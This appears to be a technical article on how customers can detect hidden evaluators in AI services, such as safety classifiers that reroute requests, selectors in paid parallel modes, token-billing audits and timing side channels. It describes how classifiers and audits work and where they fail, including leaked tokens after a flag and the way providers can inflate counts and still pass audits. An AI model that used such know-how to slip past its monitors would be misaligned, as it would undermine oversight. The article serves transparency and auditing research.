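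A single objection from a classifier can therefore determine which model writes a whole series of answers. If a classifier objects to the second message in a conversation and Opus 4.8 answers the next ten under sticky routing, there is one refusal but eleven affected answers. A developer who counts only the switch markers will miss ten of those answers.

An unconfirmed user claim from July 2026 alleges that Claude Code switched models without announcing it. The response records from those sessions could help settle the matter by showing whether another model answered and whether an earlier fallback explains the change. One message without a new notice would not be enough to prove the claim, because a conversation can stay on the fallback model after a switch that the user saw and forgot.

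### A pass leaves no record

All of these fields appear only when a classifier objects. When a classifier reads a request and finds nothing wrong, the response contains no record of the check, no score and no list of the classifiers that ran. The table shows what an API customer would see in six situations. The third row is based on Anthropic's original description of the hidden safeguard, because nobody has identified a response that the safeguard affected.

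| What happened to the request | Model named in the response | Trace of an evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier checked it | Fable 5 | None |
| A classifier checked it and let it through | Fable 5 | None |
| The hidden safeguard of June 2026 weakened the answer | Fable 5 | None |
| A classifier blocked it and there was no fallback | Fable 5 | Refusal, usually with a category |
| A classifier blocked it and Opus 4.8 answered | Opus 4.8 | Switch marker and a record of both attempts |
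| Opus 4.8 answered because of an earlier block | Opus 4.8 | Record of a fallback answer only |

Anthropic's later models are a real example of the first two rows. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude Opus 5.5 has a classifier for frontier development and Claude Opus 5 doesn't. If a student asks both models how to train a small network on a laptop, both should simply answer. The classifier would have checked only Opus 5.5's answer, but the fields in the two responses wouldn't show this.

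Counting refusals can't fill this gap. Let c be the share of requests that a classifier checks and v the share of checked requests that it flags. The share of requests with a reported refusal is then

r = c × v.

A developer who finds refusals on 0.3% of requests can't tell from that rate how many requests the classifier checked. It might check every request and flag 0.3% of them, or check one in ten and flag 3% of those. The developer can conclude only that the classifier checked at least 0.3% of requests, because it can't flag a request without checking it.

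Anthropic says on its help page that Fable 5's classifiers run "on every user request" and review everything the model reads, including files and search results as well as the user's latest message. If that is right, the missing number, c, is 1 for those classifiers taken together, and a customer's refusal rate is the rate at which they flag that customer's requests. Anthropic has disclosed much more about these classifiers than OpenAI has about its router, but it has not said how many there are, whether each one reads every request, or how close a request that passed came to being blocked.

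No field in the response can confirm the statement, so customers have to trust that it is true and that it covers every evaluator that can change an answer. Anthropic made almost the same statement in its launch-day guide on 9 June, but the guide did not mention one of the safeguards Fable 5 had at the time.

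## Paid modes that run several attempts at once

The classifiers on Claude Fable 5 are gates. Products that charge extra for more computation on each question are the most likely to use an evaluator that selects among several answers. OpenAI sells such modes as Pro, Google as Deep Think, and xAI as Heavy.

OpenAI started with o1 pro mode, part of a $200-a-month ChatGPT plan covered in *Higher Reasoning*, a December 2024 newsletter article. OpenAI's developer page *o3-pro* describes the next version only as o3 "with more compute for better responses".

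OpenAI was more specific in the GPT-5 system card, defining the Pro version as its reasoning model with a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". Test time means inference, so the phrase means that the service does several pieces of work on one question at once. OpenAI doesn't say there how many pieces there are or how the service gets a single answer from them.

Since GPT-5.6, Pro has been a setting that developers can switch on for an ordinary model. *GPT-6 Astra Pro*, a product page from the reseller OpenRouter, confirms that the "Pro" model is GPT-6 Astra with this setting on. In its guide to reasoning models, as of late November 2026, OpenAI writes that pro mode "aggregates the model work performed to produce the final answer" and bills for it at standard rates. This could mean that the service merges several drafts, but because the sentence is about billing, it may only mean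 that OpenAI adds up the tokens.

| OpenAI product | Do attempts run in parallel? | How many? | What forms the final answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | OpenAI mentions only "more compute" | No figure | No description |
| GPT-5 Pro in ChatGPT | Yes | No figure | No description |
| Pro mode for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 | OpenAI mentions only "more model work" | No figure | No description |

OpenAI doesn't name a selector in any of these descriptions. Resellers sometimes add details, as when WaveSpeedAI's *OpenAI GPT-5.5 Pro* describes that model as the ordinary GPT-5.5 with parallel test-time compute. This is plausible, but a reseller may know no more about how the model works than its customers do.

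When Google launched Deep Think in the summer of 2025, it said that the mode lets Gemini produce many ideas in parallel and revise or combine them before it answers. When xAI launched Grok 4 Heavy that same summer, it said that the mode considers several hypotheses in parallel. If Deep Think combines ideas, its answer may not match any single attempt, and no evaluator has to rank the attempts.

Parallel work doesn't always involve competing attempts. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists pro mode separately from multi-agent orchestration, which lets GPT-6 Astra divide a job among subagents that work at the same time. If one agent reads the contracts while another checks the invoices, there are no competing answers to choose from.

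Whether GPT-5 Pro uses a selector to choose among its attempts matters for safety. OpenAI didn't rerun its safety tests on Pro because it considered the ordinary reasoning model's results "strong proxies". If Pro made 16 independent attempts to answer a jailbreak prompt about non-violent crime, each with the ordinary model's 0.5% risk of being unsafe, at least one would be unsafe in 1 − 0.995¹⁶, or about 7.7%, of cases. A selector that preferred detailed answers to refusals could then return unsafe answers up to fifteen times as often as the ordinary model does, while one that marked down unsafe answers would return them less often. Outsiders can't tell whether the ordinary model's results are good proxies without knowing how Pro forms its answer.

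### From many attempts to one answer

The simplest way to combine attempts is a majority vote, which returns the most common answer. It works best when answers are short enough to match exactly, such as numbers. Voting scores answers by how often they appear, but it doesn't assess their quality, so it is better not to call it an explicit evaluator. It also avoids the problem of a reward model overrating a rare wrong answer, because a rare answer is very unlikely to win.

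A vote fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. A perfect verifier would find the right answer if at least one attempt produced it, which would happen 99.97% of the time with 16 independent attempts.

Coding tests show the difference in practice. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A system has to edit the project's code, and hidden tests check whether the edit fixed the problem. In *CWM* (2025), a report on an open model for writing code, the model scored 53.9% without extra attempts. Making several attempts and choosing the edit that appeared most often, word for word, raised the score to 58.4%. The best result, 65.8%, came from a method in which the model also wrote 40 tests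 for each problem.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab described a similar system, CodeMonkeys, in full in early 2025. First, a cheap model reads the project's files and marks the relevant ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then makes ten separate attempts at the edit, each with its own test script, and can revise its work over up to eight rounds. The three edits that pass the most tests go to a final run, where the model writes new tests to tell them apart and picks one.

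CodeMonkeys solved 57.4% of the problems, a score that newer models beat with a single attempt. At least one of its ten edits was correct for 69.8% of the problems. According to the lab, selection closed only about half the gap between a random pick and a perfect one, so a random pick would have scored roughly 45%. The lab published its costs, its code and every attempt, so anyone can look up the correct edits that the selector didn't choose, but OpenAI's customers have no comparable information about Pro.

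OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, used a trained reward model, or "critic", to choose among its attempts. According to Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, the team ran the agent on practice problems and gave each finished attempt a 1 if it passed all the tests and a 0 if it failed. Each earlier step got the next step's value multiplied by 0.99, so a step 100 before the end of a successful attempt was worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A 32-billion-parameter model learned to predict these values. Using this critic to choose among five attempts raised the agent's score from 60.6% to 66.4%.

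The choice of evaluator can matter more than whether one is used at all. *SWE-World* (2026) compares three trained verifiers on up to eight attempts per problem, all from the same model. A single attempt scored 55.0%. With eight attempts, the score rose to 59.4% and 59.6% with two earlier verifiers, and to 68.2% with the project's own. If a company disclosed only that it picked the best of eight, a reader wouldn't know whether selection had added about four points or about thirteen.

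Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding*, used a judge instead, which was the same model that made the attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 made 16 attempts at each problem and summarized each one. It then compared the summaries in a knockout tournament, with eight votes per pair. Next, it made 16 new attempts, each with the four best summaries to read, and a second tournament picked the final answer. If the first tournament stops when four summaries are left, it takes 12 pairings and the second takes 15, so one answer requires 32 full attempts and 216 votes.

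This method raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 70.9% to 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Judging doesn't explain the whole gain, because the second batch of attempts started with better information. Although the system uses only one model, it contains an explicit evaluator, because each vote is a separate call to that model made only to compare attempts.

Judging can also add very little. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two of Nvidia's open models, having the model make three attempts and judge a tournament between them added 1.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.4 on the related SWE-bench Pro. A judge can instead mark each attempt against a list of criteria specific to the task, as in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026).

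Finally, a model can read all the drafts and write a new answer. It may reject a draft as wrong, but it does so while writing the answer, and no separate component outputs a score or a choice. A service that only merges drafts therefore has no explicit evaluator, though its answers could look much like those of a service that uses a judge.

### Selectors in benchmark results

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published scores that relied on combining many attempts. *Reasoning & test-time compute*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists three scores for OpenAI's o1 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition: 74% with one attempt, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when OpenAI re-ranked 1,000 attempts. The last score does not mean that ChatGPT made 1,000 attempts at every question.

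Anthropic discussed parallel test-time compute when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. According to a passage in Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*, Anthropic's researchers had been sampling several independent lines of thought and choosing one by majority vote, by asking a second copy of Claude to check the work, or with a learned scoring function. Anthropic said the new model did not offer parallel test-time compute.

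Later in 2025, in footnotes to its benchmark results, Anthropic described a high-compute setting in which an internal scoring model chose among several attempts. The company therefore had a selector that worked on coding problems, but the footnotes only describe how it ran a test and are not evidence that any customer's request went through the scoring model. Anthropic also had an obvious reason not to use it for everyone, since making several attempts at every request would have multiplied its costs.

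### Working backwards from the price

Customers might try to work out the number of attempts from what a Pro model costs. OpenAI's *Pricing* page listed these prices for a million output tokens in September 2026:

| Model | Ordinary version | Pro version | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | $60 | $600 | 10 |
| o3 | $8 | $80 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | $10 | $120 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | $14 | $168 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | $15 | $180 | 12 |
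| GPT-5.5 | $30 | $180 | 6 |

The ratios for input tokens are the same. We can't infer from these ratios that o1-pro made ten attempts and GPT-5 Pro made twelve. In the last two rows, the ratio fell from 12 to 6 because the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 costs twice as much as that of GPT-5.4, while the Pro price stayed the same. OpenAI may have halved the number of attempts. It may also have kept the number the same and accepted a smaller profit on Pro, or decided that customers would pay more for the ordinary model.

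The price of a Pro answer has several parts:

price = n × (g + e) + h + m

Here n is the number of attempts, g is the cost of generating one, e is the cost of evaluating one, h is any fixed overhead, such as a final merging step, and m is the profit margin. Suppose that an ordinary answer sells for 1 and costs 0.5 to generate, and that OpenAI bills a Pro answer for the same number of tokens. With these invented figures, four quite different designs would all sell for 12:

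| Design | n | g | e | h | m | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 attempts and a majority vote | 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 attempts, with a judge scoring each | 8 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 drafts and a model that merges them | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 12 |
| One attempt with 12 times the computation | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

Only the design with a judge includes an explicit evaluator. If we assume that OpenAI doesn't sell Pro at a loss, the upper limit on the number of attempts is 24 at a generation cost of 0.5 and 60 at 0.2, which is too high to be useful. Some attempts might also come from a cheaper model. The Stanford lab's selector chose among edits from five different systems, and the combination did better than any of them alone.

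Even someone who knew OpenAI's total costs might miss an evaluator, because evaluators can be cheap. In CodeMonkeys, the final selection run took 5.8% of the budget and writing the tests took another 19.2%. The model also used those tests to improve its edits, so it is unclear how much of the 19.2% to count as evaluation. Slightly longer answers could add as much to the cost of a Pro mode as a selector like this one would.

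A paid mode could plausibly make a single long attempt instead. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares continuing one session with starting fresh ones. It uses Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, provided that the best attempt is always picked. This is because each of eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are ten to one that the best of the first ten beats the eleventh.

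Continuing a single session can gain more than starting new attempts for a while, but eventually new attempts become the better use of tokens. Until then, a developer with twelve times the computation could sensibly put it all into one attempt and would need no selector. OpenAI's statement that o3-pro uses more compute "to think harder" fits one longer attempt at least as well as it fits several attempts.

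OpenAI has a separate setting, reasoning effort, that controls how much the model thinks, and developers can change it with or without the current pro mode. This suggests that pro mode does more than have the model make a single longer attempt, but doesn't show what else it does.

List prices also don't indicate how many attempts the current mode makes, because OpenAI charges the same rate per token whether pro mode is on or off. The older Pro models still have separate prices, but for the newer ones any extra work shows up only in the number of tokens billed.

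## What token counts and bills reveal

For OpenAI's newer models, a customer looking for hidden attempts has to start with the token count. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. According to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them*, a token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word. The US Declaration of Independence comes to 1,695 tokens, though the count varies by model.

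Each API response includes a usage record with the number of input, output and total tokens. For reasoning models, OpenAI also reports the number of reasoning tokens, which the model writes before its answer. Customers pay the ordinary output price for these tokens but can't read them in full, though they can ask for a summary.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) reproduce one such record in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, from a maths question about a ship that they asked o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The record lists 130 input tokens and 2,950 output tokens, of which 2,624 were reasoning and the other 326 were the answer. About eight ninths of the output was therefore hidden.

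These records often contain small gaps. In a developer forum thread, *Discrepancy in Token Counts Between tiktoken and API Usage for o4-mini/gpt-4o-mini*, a model replied "Hello, world!", which is about four tokens. The record lists 214 output tokens, 192 of them reasoning, which leaves about 18 unexplained. The "non-visible formatting tokens" mentioned in OpenAI's guide are a likelier explanation than a judge. The same record has a field for rejected prediction tokens. Customers can send in text they expect the answer to repeat, and this field counts the parts the model didn't use, not discarded drafts as the name might suggest.

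Even the itemised reasoning count can be missing when a customer uses the same model through a different interface. *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a post on Google's forum, includes a record with 15 input tokens, 18 output tokens and a total of 175. The other 142 were presumably reasoning tokens, because Google's Vertex AI platform lists those separately for the same model.

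### Different designs, same bill

A usage record might list 500 visible output tokens and 8,000 hidden ones. The model may have written a single 8,000-token chain of reasoning. Or it may have written four chains of 1,900 tokens each, after which a judge wrote a 100-token assessment of each chain and the service wrote the answer from the best one (4 × 1,900 + 4 × 100 = 8,000). Five chains of 1,600 tokens with no written assessments would give the same total.

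| Design | Hidden tokens from attempts | Hidden tokens from an evaluator | Evaluator calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long chain | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Four chains and a judge | 7,600 | 400 | 4 |
| Five chains and a majority vote | 8,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Five chains and a reward model | 8,000 | 0 | 5 |

At OpenAI's listed price for GPT-5 of $10 per million output tokens, the customer would pay 8.5 cents for output under any of the four designs. The 8,000 hidden tokens wouldn't look odd either, since OpenAI's models sometimes use only a few hundred reasoning tokens on a request and sometimes use tens of thousands.

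The last row matters most here. A judge usually generates some text, even if only the letter of the better answer. But a reward model or safety classifier doesn't have to generate any, so an output-token count can be complete and accurate even if it includes nothing from either.

A provider can cover the cost of running such evaluators in its price per token, as OpenAI may have done with its older Pro models, or treat it as an overhead like electricity. Either way, the customer would pay for the evaluator without seeing it listed on the bill.

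Input token counts are more likely to reveal a judge. To assess four chains of 1,900 tokens each, the judge has to read at least 7,600 tokens. If the provider charges for the input to its internal calls, the input count will be far larger than the customer's prompt. OpenAI has a service that lets customers count a request's input tokens before sending it, so they could notice the difference.

Bills for Grok's multi-agent mode seem to reflect work that customers don't see. SpaceXSI's *Multi Agent*, the developer guide for this xAI product, explains that 4 or 16 agents discuss a request and a leader agent writes the answer. Customers pay for every agent's input, output and reasoning tokens, but by default they receive only the leader's tool calls and answer. APIYI, a reseller, reports that a prompt of about 40 tokens led to a charge for 39,263 input tokens and 9,997 output tokens. APIYI has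 no inside knowledge and this is only one measurement, but the charge is consistent with the billing rule.

A large input token count shows that something behind the service read a lot of text, but that reader may not have been an evaluator. The agents might have been reading search results or one another's messages.

### Checking whether the count is true

All this assumes that the provider reports token counts honestly. In the position paper *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that customers need a way to check. They found that four OpenAI reasoning models produced between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for each token of the answer, so customers couldn't see at least 96% of the output they paid for.

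The paper distinguishes two ways a provider can overcharge. In token inflation, the provider overstates the amount of reasoning or pads it with useless text. In call inflation, it makes or claims unnecessary calls to models and tools. The distinction helps in finding evaluators because a judge's assessment is a separate call. An audit could confirm all 8,000 tokens in the example without showing how many calls the provider made.

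Most of the audits that researchers have built check tokens. CoIn, which Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, designed for hidden reasoning, makes the provider commit to a record that it can't later change. It works as follows:

1. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks. It computes a fingerprint for each token from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the token and of its block.
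2. It turns each fingerprint into a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes. It then hashes these codes in pairs, and the results in pairs, until a single code is left. This structure is a hash tree, and the provider gives the final code to an independent auditor.
3. If a customer asks for a check, the auditor requests the fingerprints of some randomly chosen tokens, plus the codes needed to recompute the final one. A match shows that those fingerprints were in the original tree.
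4. Two small neural networks then score whether the sampled tokens fit their block and whether the block is relevant to the answer, since a provider could have put padding in the tree.

The networks in the last step are themselves scorers and generate no text. Each takes two embeddings and outputs a number between 0 and 1.

Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, an open model. It detected up to 94.7% of inflated cases on average, but only when there were three fake tokens for every real one. When 10% of the tokens were fake, it detected 40.1%. The network that compares blocks with answers also wrongly flagged about 12% of the clean examples, partly because some genuine reasoning has little to do with the final answer.

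That last problem could be worse for a service that honestly runs several attempts. If three of four attempts end in a wrong answer and the service discards them, their text may look irrelevant to the answer the customer gets. CoIn might then treat them as padding, although the model did write them. The CoIn experiments didn't include this case.

Wang and colleagues instead trained small language models to predict the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and the answer. An auditor can compare the prediction with the bill without seeing the hidden reasoning for that request, but the provider has to release examples of its reasoning to train the models.

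With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average error was about 18% on general questions, 31% on maths, 34% on medicine and 35% on coding. For a coding request with 8,000 hidden tokens, a 35% error means the prediction is 2,800 tokens too high or too low. The judge's assessments in the earlier example took only 400 tokens, or 5%. Predicted totals for many requests were more accurate, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but they were still off by 5.6% to 13.6%. So the predictor is much too imprecise to detect a judge that writes short assessments.

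### Why a dishonest provider can pass

These audits are also weaker against a determined cheat than their own tests suggest. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested CoIn, the length predictor and a third audit for services that show their reasoning. Those services still need an audit because the same text can be split into tokens in different ways, so even a customer who reads all of it can't be sure of the count.

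| Audit | What it checks | Inflation that went undetected |
|---|---|---|
| CoIn | Whether hidden text is relevant to the answer | 1,469% on average |
| Length predictor | Whether the reported count is close to an estimate | 247% on average, after the provider tampered with the training data |
| Statistical audit | Whether counts are consistent over many requests | 50.85% in total over 1,000 requests |

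Inflation of 1,469% would raise an honest $100 charge to about $1,569. This is the highest of several results against CoIn, and it comes from fairly short reasoning, mostly under 1,800 tokens. Shorter reasoning generally allowed greater percentage inflation, so the figure for an 8,000-token chain might well be lower. The experiments show what a dishonest provider could do, but they aren't evidence that OpenAI or anyone else has done it.

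Hoque and colleagues trace the three audits' failures to the fact that the provider runs the model and the tokenizer and also supplies the evidence the auditor examines. Each audit checks a substitute, such as relevance or a plausible length, instead of observing the model generate tokens, and a provider can pass that check without having done the work. Better scoring makes cheating harder but doesn't fix this, because the evidence still comes from the company under audit. Hoque and colleagues don't claim that a reliable audit is impossible.

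One remedy it discusses is secure hardware that counts tokens and signs a receipt. This would work for visible reasoning. If the reasoning is hidden, the provider could submit text that the model never wrote while answering, so the proof would also have to cover the model's computation. In the example, even a perfect receipt would prove only that the service generated 8,000 hidden tokens, which all four designs do.

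### What an honest count rules out

An accurate count of hidden tokens can set an upper limit on the number of attempts. The limit is the number of hidden tokens divided by the fewest tokens an attempt needs. If a service used 8,000 hidden tokens and each attempt needs at least 1,000, it made at most eight attempts. A record with 192 reasoning tokens rules out sixteen long attempts. But this works only if the provider counts discarded attempts, and a company could charge only for the winning one.

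Sending the same question repeatedly might help show whether a Pro mode makes several independent attempts or runs one longer chain. Suppose that in ordinary mode the question takes 2,000 hidden tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 600, or 30% of the average. If Pro mode makes n independent attempts of the same kind, the average is multiplied by n but the standard deviation only by √n. Four attempts would average 8,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,200, or 15%. A single chain that was always four times as long would also average 8,000, but with a standard deviation of 2,400, still 30%.

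A customer could send the same question a hundred times in each mode and compare the spreads in token counts, which would be enough to distinguish a 15% spread from a 30% one. The result would be suggestive at best, because a long chain's length might vary less for other reasons, and a service might stop early once its attempts agree. Even a clear result would reveal only the number of attempts, because five chains with a majority vote would have the same average and spread as the same five with a reward model.

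Customers don't get a count of evaluator calls because the usage record has no field for one. In Microsoft's *ResponseUsageOutputTokensDetails interface*, for instance, the breakdown of output tokens lists only reasoning tokens. Anthropic's per-attempt records are more detailed and list the models that tried to answer, but not the classifiers that let a request through.

A useful field would list each evaluator call, what it scored, how many candidates it compared, and whether the service used the result for selecting, gating or routing. It would have to include evaluators that generated no tokens and checks the request passed, and show zero when no evaluator ran. In the example, it would show 4 calls for the judge, 5 for the reward model and 0 for the other two designs.

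Providers already count some internal events separately from tokens. SpaceXSI, for example, reports the tools its agents used in their own field, even though it hides most of what the agents wrote. A provider could similarly report the number of evaluator calls without revealing the text of the reasoning or how the evaluator works. Customers would have to trust that number, as they do with token counts. But a company that ran a reward model and reported zero calls would be giving false information, whereas now it can leave the reward model unmentioned.

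## What response times reveal

Running a reward model takes time even if it adds nothing to the token count. Customers can measure response times themselves instead of relying on the provider's usage record, so these times are partly independent evidence.

Most services stream their answers, which means they send the text as the model writes it. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, divide the wait for a streamed answer into two parts. The time to first token runs from sending the request to receiving the first piece of text. It mostly reflects queueing for a free machine and reading the prompt, which takes longer for longer prompts. The gap between tokens mostly reflects how fast the model generates, because it has to finish one token before it can start the next. For an answer of N tokens,

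total time = time to first token + the N − 1 gaps that follow.

If the first token takes half a second and the rest of a 400-token answer arrives at 20-millisecond intervals, the whole answer takes about 8.5 seconds. Hidden reasoning tokens delay the first visible token, and 2,000 of them at the same speed would add 40 seconds.

A classifier that evaluates the prompt before the model reads it will delay the first token, and one that has to approve each piece of text will lengthen the gaps between pieces. But a busy server can also cause both delays.

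### The Stanford audit of prompt caches

The best timing audit so far looked for prompt caching. For each token in a prompt, a model computes numbers that it needs when it processes later tokens. If a service stores these numbers, then when another prompt begins with the same text, the model only has to read the new part, and the first token of its response arrives sooner. A cache is a part of the serving stack that customers can't see, though it isn't an evaluator, because it doesn't score anything.

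Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and early October 2024. Their prompts were strings of 5,000 random letters, so a new prompt was practically certain not to match anything in a cache. The main test worked like this:

1. To time an uncached prompt, they sent a new random string and asked for one token of output, so that the total response time was the time to first token.
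2. To time a cached prompt, they sent another random string between one and 25 times, giving the service a chance to store it. They then sent a string with the same first 95% and a different ending, and timed that.
3. They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order, so that a busy spell on the servers would affect both kinds alike.
4. They compared the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

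For every time t, this test compares the share of cached prompts answered within t with the share of uncached ones. Let D be the largest lead that the cached prompts have at any t. If caching makes no difference, the probability of a lead at least that large is roughly

p ≈ exp(−nD²),

where n is the number of timings of each kind. Gu and colleagues required p to be below 10⁻⁸, and stricter still when they ran several tests on one service. With 250 timings, 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a D of about 0.27. For example, 60% of the cached prompts might have an answer by a moment when only 33% of the uncached ones do.

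Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. To find out who shared each cache, they had one account send the first string and another send the second. At seven providers, a prompt from one customer sped up the answer to an unrelated customer. For Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, they found sharing only within an organisation. This matches what Anthropic and OpenAI had documented, which is good evidence that the method works. At least five providers made changes after the researchers told them about the results.

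The timings also suggest that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns texts into embeddings, is a decoder rather than an encoder, the other common design. OpenAI had not published this detail. In a decoder, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so the stored numbers for the start of a text can be reused when the ending changes. An encoder can't reuse them, because each token draws on the whole text. OpenAI's model responded faster when only the beginning of a text matched an earlier one. Gu and colleagues also checked that the returned embedding changed with the ending, so the service wasn't simply sending back a stored result.

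That inference worked because the two designs would produce different results in the same test. The audit as a whole worked because the auditor could switch the cache on by repeating a prompt and off by sending a new one, while the model, prompt length and network stayed the same. If the response times then differed, little besides the cache could explain the difference. The audit was also cheap, at no more than $8.44 for a test of one of the chat models.

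A negative result is weak evidence that a service doesn't use caching. DeepSeek's API reported how many tokens came from its cache, so Gu and colleagues knew that they had hit it, but the response times showed no significant difference. The tests detected caching in eight of 17 services, so the true number could be higher.

### Faster decoding, and caches since 2024

When users can't turn an evaluator on or off, response times can show that something varies but usually not what. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) timed the first 100 tokens of GPT-4's answers to easy prompts, such as counting to 100, and to harder ones, such as writing a program that tests for prime numbers. The June 2023 release was equally fast on both. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo was about 10% faster on the easy prompts than on the harder ones, and the April 2024 release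 was twice as fast on the easy prompts.

They suspected techniques such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This is faster than generating them one by one with the large model. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects. Easy text is faster because the small model predicts more of it correctly.

When a large model checks a small model's draft, the purpose is to produce what the large model would have written anyway, but sooner. This check isn't an evaluator in the sense that matters here, although it resembles a verifier. A router that sent easy prompts to a smaller model would be an evaluator, and it could produce the same difference in speed. Carlini and Nasr didn't try to identify the technique, and their comparison couldn't have separated these two explanations, because the easy and hard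 prompts differed in more than one way.

They also ran into two practical problems. Claude 3 sometimes sent several tokens in one network packet, so they had to use packet sizes to work out the timing of individual tokens. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a 2026 survey, similarly notes that in speculative decoding, packet sizes and the boundaries between drafting rounds can reveal more than elapsed time alone. The other problem was that timing patterns changed. One learned from GPT-3.5 became useless after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

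A newer cache audit shows how much timing tests can miss, even with a switch. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) repeated the Stanford method on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. Fahey found no cache sharing between accounts that used these providers directly. Sharing reappeared when he went through the reseller OpenRouter, which by default sends its customers' requests under its own credentials. Of the requests he tested this way, sharing affected all of those at Groq but only 4.8% of those at OpenAI.

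When Fahey used a single account directly, all three caches were working, but the timings gave three different pictures:

| Provider | Average first wait, uncached | Average first wait, cached | Did the timing test detect a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 0.445 s | 0.403 s | Yes |
| OpenAI | 0.825 s | 0.784 s | No |
| Groq | 0.460 s | 0.766 s | Yes, but cached prompts were slower on average |

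The gap was about 40 milliseconds at both Fireworks and OpenAI, but only the Fireworks times were regular enough for the test to detect it. At OpenAI and Groq, the usage records showed that the cache was working. A cache should make the first token arrive sooner, so without Groq's record, an auditor might have concluded that Groq had no cache.

### What streaming rules out

Timing is more helpful for judging whether a service chose among complete answers, because the service can't choose until they have been written. If a 400-token answer starts to arrive after half a second, and the model is writing the text as it appears, no evaluator compared it with finished alternatives. To run best-of-n sampling on whole answers, the service would have to write all 400 tokens of each candidate within that half second, at 800 tokens a second or more. A quick first token followed by a steady flow is therefore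 fairly good evidence against this kind of selection.

A response that starts quickly isn't evidence against evaluators that work without a complete answer. A router may have picked the model, a classifier may be checking the text as it is generated, and a search procedure may be choosing the answer a few words at a time.

The argument also depends on the text being sent as the model writes it. Customers can see when text leaves the provider's gateway, the last program it passes through, but not when the model wrote it. Yan and Zhang used this to build a privacy defence that makes a cached prompt look uncached. Their gateway delays every piece of the stream by the same amount, so the wait for the first piece is longer but the gaps between pieces do not change. They tested it on servers running open models, which does not show that any company uses it. But a service could use the same method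 to replay an answer that an evaluator had already selected. If the gateway delayed only the first token, the rest of the finished text would arrive in a burst, which a customer could notice.

With a reasoning model, a service could also generate several hidden drafts, have an evaluator pick one, and then let the model write the visible answer from it. The answer would stream live, but only after a selection the customer never saw.

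| What the customer observes | Explanations that fit |
|---|---|
| Quick first token, steady flow | Ordinary generation, with or without a router or a parallel classifier |
| Long first wait, steady flow | Queueing, a long prompt, hidden reasoning, selection, a safety check, or a blocked first attempt and a fallback |
| Long first wait, then a burst | Finished text that the service held back for some reason |
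| A pause partway through | A busy server, a slow network, or a classifier that called for a closer review |
| Tokens arriving in clumps | Speculative decoding, packets that hold several tokens, or selection a few words at a time |

An auditor could narrow down the second row by changing the length of the answer. The auditor could give the model a long text and ask it to copy out either the first 50 words or the first 1,000. The two prompts would be almost the same, and copying should need little reasoning. If the service streams live, the wait before the first text arrives should hardly change. If it completes the answer before sending any of it, that wait should be about 25 seconds longer for the longer request, at 20 milliseconds per token.

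Such a result would show that the service holds answers back, but not that it selects among them. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a delay that involves no selection. When a user may be violating its policies, OpenAI may run additional checks on a response and start streaming it only if it passes. The copying test could also miss a service that selects among answers only for hard questions.

### Classifiers that add almost no delay

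An evaluator that can block an answer doesn't have to hold the text back while it checks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system from Anthropic in which one classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer as the model writes it. At every token, the second classifier predicts whether the full answer will be harmful, and the service stops the stream if the score gets too high. They wanted to preserve streaming and the time to first token.

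The classifiers add an estimated 23.7% to the computation needed to run the guarded model. This figure is based on the cost per token in a sample of traffic, not on measured delays, and an answer needn't take 23.7% longer if the classifiers run on other hardware at the same time. A mistake in an earlier test version shows how loosely computation and delay can be linked. Testers could receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer, or about two and a half seconds of text at 20 milliseconds per token, so the system was clearly sending text without waiting for the classifier.

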